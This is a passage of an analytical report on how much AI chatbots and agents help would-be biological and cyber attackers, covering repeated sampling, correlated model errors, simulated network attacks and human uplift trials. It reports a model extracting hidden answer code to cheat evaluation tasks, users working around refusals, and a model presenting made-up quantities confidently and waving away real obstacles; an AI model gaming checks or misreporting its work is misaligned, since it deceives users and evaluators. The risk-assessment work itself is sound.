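The threshold is 3 for a chatbot that is right 75% of the time. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* rejected wrong advice only about 1.4 times as often as right advice, so their judgement did more harm than good. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, so the threshold was 1. Participants rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 66%.

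If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 9, and at 99% it is 99. As chatbots improve, a novice's doubts become less useful unless the novice can test the advice. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the model did better on biology questions. The threshold is probably higher in a real project, because someone who correctly rejects an instruction still has to find a better one.

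The effect of wrongly rejecting good advice compounds over several steps. Suppose a project has ten steps and the chatbot has a 90% chance of being right about each. An attacker who follows all its advice, and carries it out perfectly, has a 35% chance of success. Another attacker catches and corrects half of the chatbot's errors, but also replaces 10% of its good advice with something that doesn't work. This attacker has an 86% chance of success at each step and a 22% chance overall.

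Unreliability then hinders attackers both by leading them to follow wrong advice and by making them distrust right advice. Slow, ambiguous feedback makes this distrust worse. In the laboratory example above, a novice who abandoned the chatbot's advice after two failures would be rejecting good advice half the time.

It is hard to say how common such distrust is. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research. But the researchers wrote the cases to make either diagnosis plausible, so the students may have had good reason to keep their own. Bean and colleagues suspect that even occasional errors could lead people to disregard a chatbot.

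### An attacker with weeks to spend

The people in these experiments had little time and little at stake. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each to consider one or two imaginary illnesses, and conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted just over a minute on average. Attackers with weeks to spend can reread the advice, ask follow-up questions, look for contradictions, test it, and learn to use a chatbot well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also found a gap between a model's test scores and its usefulness to novices, and predicts that people's ability to get help from models will change as they become more familiar with them.

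Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing information. The illnesses in the study were also common, so people without a chatbot often had some idea of what was wrong. Most attackers would face a less familiar task, so they would do worse without a chatbot, and one could help them more.

Other parts of the findings probably carry over to attackers. A novice does not learn which details the chatbot needs, or which of two plausible suggestions is right, just by having extra time or strong motivation. Shaw and Nave's payments reduced people's mistakes but did not eliminate overreliance. However, no experiment can offer stakes as high as an attacker's.

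Extra time also helps some attackers more than others. In a month, a hacker could test hundreds of pieces of advice, while a novice in a laboratory might complete two experiments and be unsure how to interpret the results.

Not every attacker will use the time to check. Aum Shinrikyo had years to check its work but ignored the fact that its mice stayed healthy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use such systems, describes a study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much tended not to read the task properly, to copy whole paragraphs, and to accept false claims even after hesitating.

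## Do repeated questions and several models make up for errors?

An attacker who can't judge a chatbot's answer can ask again, or ask a different chatbot. If each answer has a chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a chatbot is right 30% of the time, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 83% in five tries and 97% in ten.

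However, about seven of those ten answers will be wrong. Someone who picks one at random has a 30% chance of being right, the same as if they had asked once. Repetition helps only if the user can pick out the right answer. A car owner who asks which fuse controls the radio can pull each suggested fuse until the radio goes silent. But if they ask how tightly to fasten a bolt and get ten different figures, they learn only that the chatbot is unreliable on this point.

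### Finding an answer and recognising it

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) systematically studied asking a model the same question many times, which it calls "repeated sampling". It distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer is right, from precision, how often one can identify the right answers among the model's answers.

One test used real faults in published software, where a program can check each proposed repair automatically. A cheap model repaired 15.9% of the faults with one try per fault and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one try. Repetition could also save money. Five tries per fault with the cheap model cost about $11 in total and repaired 30% of the faults, while one try per fault with GPT-4o cost $39 and repaired 24%.

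These gains are much smaller than the formula predicts. If the model had been 15.9% likely to repair each fault on every try, five tries would have repaired 58% of the faults. Even 250 tries repaired fewer than that. The model repaired some faults easily and others almost never, so the extra tries mostly went to faults that it had little chance of repairing on any one try.

Repetition can turn a very small chance of success into a useful one. On a set of competitive programming problems, going from one try per problem to 10,000 raised the share that one small model solved at least once from 0.02% to 7.1%. But repetition can't help when the chance is zero. A family of older models solved none of the same problems, even with as many tries.

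Brown and colleagues also tested mathematics problems without an automatic check. When one model's tries per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems it answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers then tried three common ways of choosing a final answer, such as taking the most frequent one or having another model score them all. With the method that improved most over the same range, the share of problems with a correct final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

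Taking the most frequent answer fails when the answer a model is most likely to give is wrong, because more tries only make that answer more likely to be chosen. People can also have trouble picking out the right answer. In the Oxford study of medical advice, users identified the chatbots' good suggestions only slightly better than chance.

### When the check makes mistakes

Most checks lie somewhere between a perfect test and a guess. Suppose that a share r of the answers are right, and that the check accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

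(r × a) / (r × a + (1 − r) × b)

If 30% of answers are right, and a check accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, then 66% of accepted answers are right. A user who keeps asking until the check accepts an answer needs 2.4 tries on average. More tries make it more likely that the check will accept an answer, but the chance that the accepted answer is right stays at 66%.

A better check raises the limit, mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. If it accepts only 5% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 66% to 89%. If it accepts every right answer but still accepts 20% of wrong ones, the share rises only to 68%. The difference arises because accepting a wrong answer ends the search, while the user can try again after rejecting a right one.

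A novice's judgement is a much weaker check. Participants in a study by Villavicencio and colleagues accepted 82% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. If a novice judged answers this well and used a chatbot that was right 30% of the time, only 43% of the answers they accepted would be right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the problem in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They took programs that had passed a basic set of tests and ran them through a much more thorough set. Programs from weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough tests. As a result, many weaker models could not match a single try by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries.

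The researchers also found that answers accepted after many tries were wrong more often than answers accepted early. This is again because questions differ in difficulty, not because the model gets worse with each try. Easy questions soon get a right answer, so those still open after many tries are mostly hard ones. The model gives many wrong answers to hard questions, and the check mistakenly accepts some of them.

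For example, suppose a chatbot is right 55% of the time on half of the questions and 5% on the other half, which still averages 30%. As before, the check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Number of tries | Questions with a right answer accepted | Questions with a wrong answer accepted | Questions with nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| As many as it takes | 52% | 48% | 0% |

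Unlimited tries nearly double the number of right answers but more than triple the number of wrong ones. An attacker who loses almost nothing by acting on a wrong answer therefore benefits from continuing to ask, while one for whom a wrong answer is a critical error would often do better to stop early and accept having no answer.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they examined. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. With some models, though, the rate of wrongly accepted programs rose slowly, and many more tries were worthwhile. The experiments used simple programming tasks and models from 2024 or earlier, but the formula applies to any check that sometimes passes a wrong answer.

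Newer models can also find flaws in the check. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A user who relies on an automatic check may therefore receive something that passes the check but doesn't do what they asked for.

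### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Comparing several models is another kind of check. Suppose that three models each answer a yes-or-no question and are right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

If three models are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 70% of the time, so the second and third models add nothing. A vote can even lower accuracy on questions that most models get wrong. If three independent models are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

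Real models fall between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
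|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. People would probably also agree on it more often than chance predicts. But the overlap affects an attacker who wants a second opinion in the same way, whatever its cause.

Suppose that two models are each right half the time on questions with four options. If they chose their wrong answers at random, an answer on which they agreed would be right 75% of the time. If they gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, as on Helm, it would be right 62.5% of the time. Agreement would still raise the user's chance of having the right answer, but by 12.5 percentage points instead of 25.

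Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size or design. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find by comparing models.

The same overlap makes it less useful to ask one chatbot to check another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked as correct any wrong answer that it would have given too. Some graders especially overrated models from their own company.

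Even many models may provide few independent chances. In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of these rejections may have been sound, since some applicants were presumably a poor match for the job.

The leaderboard questions test general knowledge, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact percentages may not hold for technical advice or for current models. Other models can still be useful despite the overlap. Published work, some of which Brown and colleagues cite, finds that several models together can provide more than any one of them alone, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had several to choose from.

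### Retries against simulated networks

Hacking is well suited to repeated attempts because the attacker can often see at once whether a step has worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI agents can carry out a complete attack on them without human help. The attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

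AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

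The newest results are for Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Simulated network | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
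| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

An attacker needs only one success, so repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The attacker can see which attempt gained control of the network, so no expert has to identify it.

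The average number of steps completed is a poor guide here. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but never completed the whole attack in ten attempts, so those attempts would have been no use to someone who needed all of it to work. Ten attempts are also too few to show that a model can't succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about 5% of the time. Twelve successes out of 12 are more informative, since a model with a success rate below 78% would achieve that less than 5% of the time.

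Agents also go back and try again within a single attempt when something fails. This may partly explain why models got further in The Last Ones when AISI let them process more text. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

Repeated attempts cost little compared with human labour. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But the more reliable a model is, the less an attacker gains from repeating whole attacks.

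Repeated attempts did not help the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the best result on The Last Ones in July, The Decoder reports, but failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Its chance of success on each attempt may therefore have been small rather than zero.

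Failure has fewer consequences in the simulations than it would in reality. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team trying to stop the attack, and in The Last Ones the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Thesis9 reports that a setup error also gave the models on Zero Energy more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would get less help from them.

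The earlier formula for repeated attempts shows how much defenders could reduce an attacker's chance of success. With a 30% chance of success per attempt and no penalty for failure, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of eventual success falls to 68%, and if half of failures end it, the chance falls to 46%. Such defenders make much less difference when the attacker's model succeeds almost every time, unless they also stop attempts that would otherwise have worked.

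### The costs of asking again

Each new answer takes time to test. The novice discussed earlier ruins half of all attempts through clumsiness. If the advice is right only 30% of the time and the novice asks for new advice after each failure, the first success takes 6.7 attempts on average. That is just over an hour if each attempt takes ten minutes, but about three months if each takes two weeks, as in some laboratory work, and the supplies may run out before then.

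More answers also mean more contradictions. If two independent chatbots are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they will disagree on 42% of them. A user who picks between the conflicting answers at random will still be right 70% of the time overall, no more often than with one chatbot. The disagreements do show which answers most need checking, which helps a user who can check them. A novice who can't may lose confidence in advice that was right. In a laboratory trial with novices, heavier use of AI did not predict success, so more consultation is evidently not enough by itself.

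Finally, each question gives the provider another chance to notice what the user is doing. If each one has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm, someone who asks ten questions has an 18% chance of raising at least one. Asking each question five times increases this to 64%. The true increase could be larger, because providers also consider questions together. OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to consider several conversations together, and that its Astra model refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Someone who keeps asking about the same dangerous subject may therefore get less help over time.

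## What did trials of written plans and biology questions find?

Many trials of uplift ask people to write a plan or answer hard questions, using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Nobody carries out the plans, so researchers can study dangerous subjects without anyone making anything dangerous.

### How such a trial works

Ideally, researchers randomly assign who gets the chatbot. If people could choose, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick it, and their better results would look like uplift. With random assignment, any other differences between the groups are due to chance, and they matter less as the groups get larger. Experts then grade everyone's work, preferably without knowing who had the chatbot.

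The result also depends on what the experts grade. Suppose Ann and Ben each write a plan for replacing a clutch, and a mechanic marks both against a list of 20 points. Ann covers 19 points but forgets to reconnect the clutch to the pedal. Ben covers only 14, but they include every essential one. Ann scores 95% on average quality and Ben scores 70%, but only Ben's plan would produce a car that drives. If the mechanic counted critical errors instead, Ben's plan would rank higher, because it has none and Ann's has one.

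Average scores can show that AI help is improving long before anyone writes a workable plan, but they can't show how close anyone is to writing one.

### The early trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial that used models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three researchers played attackers and planned a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had a different chatbot as well. The 12 teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

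Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, with four scoring the biology and four the practical operations. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so good logistics could not fully make up for very poor biology. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory.

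With twelve teams, the trial was too small to show that the chatbots made no difference. Its statistics imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the study's limitations, Walsh (2024) quotes its conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, which is a firmer claim than the trial can support.

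Differences between the teams mattered more than access to a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added two teams whose members knew little about biology or chatbots. Both had a chatbot and scored 2.12 and 1.25. Another extra team, whose members were very experienced with chatbots, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But they succeeded mainly by carefully reading academic papers, and the experts graded their plan less strictly than the others.

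Refusals also affected the result, as one chatbot declined so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to searching the internet. The other answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers, and one team said that "when you add verification, it may be a net neutral". Another team was pleased with this chatbot's help but produced the lowest-scoring plan of the original 12. The lack of uplift could therefore mean that the models knew too little, refused too often, or made errors that cancelled out their help.

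A second early trial found small gains. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they made.

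The graders did not know which answers had come from people with AI. If an answer left out a step, they gave no credit for later steps in the same part, because those steps could not then succeed. But each question covered a different process, so that no participant would learn how to make a complete weapon. The scores therefore don't show whether anyone could have planned one from start to finish.

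The biologists may have gained more because they used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists'. OpenAI observed that students spent a lot of time trying to get around the refusals. But the biologists also knew more, so they could ask better questions and recognise better answers. The trial can't separate these two explanations.

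It was also too small to detect moderate effects, with about 25 people in each group. A trial needs about 200 people with AI and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. OpenAI pointed out that ordinary significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, but missing a real danger may be the worse mistake here.

Both trials used models that are now more than three years old. RAND has since published the opposite view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

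### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

The clearest evidence of uplift on written tasks comes from Zhang and colleagues. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight sets. Some were questions about laboratory problems, and others were long programming or design exercises. Participants with AI could use several leading 2025 models side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

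Ten of the participants, most from fields such as English, psychology and film, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between having access to AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the long exercises, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. The ratio of the two accuracy rates was about 3.4. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The table gives average scores for some of the sets.

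| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on practical work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the programming exercises | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The long design exercise was the exception, although the difference between its two scores could be due to chance. The researchers gave both groups the most important source, the scientific paper on which the exercise was based. Uplift may have been small because the baseline was unusually good. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this exercise harder to interpret.

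Scores on the question sets were low partly because many questions had several correct options, and participants had to select all of them and no incorrect ones. A novice who picked only three of the four correct options got the question wrong.

Experts without AI had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts scored 22.2% on the virology questions and 31.0% on practical work with pathogens. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. But time alone did not bring novices close to the experts, since novices with only the internet had just as long and did far worse.

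Refusals were much less of an obstacle than they had been for RAND's teams. About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The figure of 57 is a rough estimate of the gain, because only ten people answered all the questions in the six sets. Each worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between two groups could not distort the result. But a different ten people might have gained much more or much less.

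### Models alone and people using them

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices who could consult it and several other models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%.

Part of this gap exists because the researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers. A novice who has several models must guess which one to believe. On the questions about pathogens, the novices with AI and the average model alone both scored about 41%.

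The novices also beat the models on one set of questions, Humanity's Last Exam, which has very difficult questions from many fields. They scored 27.8%, and the best model scored 21.1%. Working with the models may have helped them on these less structured questions. However, a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, so the novices' score may be too high.

Zhang and colleagues looked at participants' written responses for signs of how they had used the models. About 81% of those with AI asked for direct answers to key questions, and 83% tried to verify what the models told them. About half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. The researchers describe participants as highly deferential to the models overall, but suspect that some novices lost points by relying on them too little.

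Even after checking, people judged their own answers poorly. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Those without AI were even more overconfident and were right about 35% of the time when they said the same. An attacker who felt certain of each step would therefore still get many of them wrong.

AI may have helped mainly by exposing mistakes. The share of responses in which someone corrected a major error was an estimated 37 percentage points higher with AI, although the 95% interval runs from 6 to 67 points and a language model classified the responses. AI had no clear effect on how often people did independent research. Only 12% of participants with AI said error detection was its most useful contribution, so they may not have noticed what helped them most.

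A model sometimes does better alone than a novice does with its help, so its test score can overstate what the novice will achieve, as in the Oxford study of medical advice. This gap is poor protection against misuse, because the novice could close much of it by copying the model's answer, which takes no skill in biology.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Answering separate questions correctly is easier than writing a complete plan in which every part has to work. Anthropic has tested such plans since 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

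Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's 2025 trials as notable. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with those safeguards.

A later trial, which Anthropic ran for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, counted critical errors. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult procedure that scientists had already published. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

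The last column of the table, calculated from Anthropic's averages, shows what share of protocols would have no critical failures if all 18 failures were equally likely and independent.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Expected share with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
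| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's threshold for notable capability | – | 1.8 | 15% |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. The model working alone did at least as well as the typical biologist using it, so the gap Zhang and colleagues found among novices also appeared among people with doctorates.

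Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its users made more critical errors. This may be chance, or it may be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either way, trials of this size can't rank models that are close in ability.

### Why a much better plan can still be unworkable

Cutting the average from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely in the table. But the chance is still below 1%, because a protocol has to avoid all 18 failures. The average would have to fall to about 0.7 for half of all protocols to be flawless. Even a group that reached Anthropic's threshold would usually produce protocols that fail.

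These percentages are too low if some writers avoid nearly every error and others make many, but none of the 12 protocols written with Mythos Preview was flawless.

The outcome also depends on who uses the plan. Suppose AI reduces the plan's critical errors from seven to four. A novice with a 50% chance of finding and correcting each error would end up with a sound plan 6.3% of the time, up from 0.8%. For an expert with a 90% chance of correcting each one, the figure would rise from 48% to 66%. The novice's chance becomes eight times as high but rises by less than six percentage points, while the expert's rises by 18.

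Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 supports the idea that users differ in this way. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Reviewers found figures that turned out to be guesses and others that were off by roughly a factor of ten. The model also assured users that real obstacles did not matter, then readily changed its plan when someone objected.

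Errors in the original idea are especially hard to fix by adding detail. In another trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists each had 16 hours to write an open-ended attack plan. Graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This may make a plan longer, better organised and more convincing without giving it any chance of success. The graders judged none of the ten plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

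Teams with a wider range of skills also fell short. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. According to the card, the model's work in chemistry was also harder to check because the model presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up.

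The same card reports a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only internet access. One unusually weak or strong chemist in the group of three could have changed the estimate a great deal.

The results were more impressive in a defensive exercise, in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialists on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

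The model may therefore supply much of the knowledge that separates a specialist from another trained biologist. But every pair had AI, so the exercises did not measure uplift directly. The graders also compared the plans with one another, so a plan rated as good as a specialist's could still contain a critical error.

Experts who used the models to develop attack scenarios rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible, unlike the plans by people without weapons expertise. But the experts had helped write the scenarios they were rating. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, they also disagreed about how much the model helped. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it the lowest possible score.

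An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. But it objects that this judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no independent organisation checked it. Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the findings for 5.1 may be out of date.

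### How much weight the results can bear

All these trials had small samples, which weakens some findings more than others. The early trials could easily have missed a moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues found large gains across many kinds of question, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them, though their exact size is uncertain. Every plan in Anthropic's 2026 trials had serious flaws, which is also informative. But even if 5% of people could write a plan without serious flaws, a group of 12 would include none of them 54% of the time.

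Participants always know whether they have AI, because researchers have no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People who expect it to help may try harder, and people without it may become discouraged. This could exaggerate the measured uplift, although enthusiasm alone seems unlikely to raise scores on difficult virology questions from 5% to 28%.

Graders may also be able to guess who had AI. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI wrote longer responses with more step-by-step lists. OpenAI noted that people with GPT-4 might get higher marks for completeness because a model writes everything down, while people often leave out details they have found. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the style of the answer can't affect the mark.

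Participants had weaker incentives than an attacker would. Most of those in Zhang and colleagues' study were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to keep checking a doubtful answer. Stronger motivation would probably improve results both with and without AI, so it could raise or lower uplift.

Expert graders can miss errors too. In the RAND trial, the experts scored each plan alone and then discussed it, starting with the person who had given the lowest score. Scores fell by more than half a point on average after discussion, which suggests that individual graders had missed flaws that a colleague could point out. If so, some plans in other trials may have more critical errors than their graders found. Graders can also reject an unusual approach that would have worked.

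Finally, nobody had to carry out the plans. This makes written success look more dangerous than it is, because even a perfect protocol takes skill to carry out. Anthropic notes that the procedure in its protocol trial remains difficult even for experts. But the lack of a practical test can also make written failure look too reassuring, because someone who tries a flawed plan may discover the flaw, ask the chatbot about it and try again, as the novices in the laboratory trial with 153 participants could. Grading a plan once doesn't distinguish a critical error that would be discovered on the first afternoon from one that would be discovered only after a year of wasted work.

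## What did trials in real laboratories find?

In a laboratory trial, people do the work instead of describing it, so the result of the experiment replaces the opinion of a grader.

The research non-profit Active Site ran the largest such trial, with 153 novices, in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers recalls that they ran it because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. Active Site compares answering such questions to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone will drive.

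### How the trial worked

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in total.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks. Three "core" tasks modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid, and an extra task, measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could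 try each task as often as they liked.

The AI group could use leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, without the safety filters that screen ordinary users' conversations. The control group's computers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them, and neither could ask a person for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

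Participants handed in their samples under code names, and two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups so that other scientists could test them without knowing who had used AI. Someone grading a written plan, by contrast, may recognise a chatbot's style.

### Success rates with and without AI

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did, as did five of the 76 people without AI.

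| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

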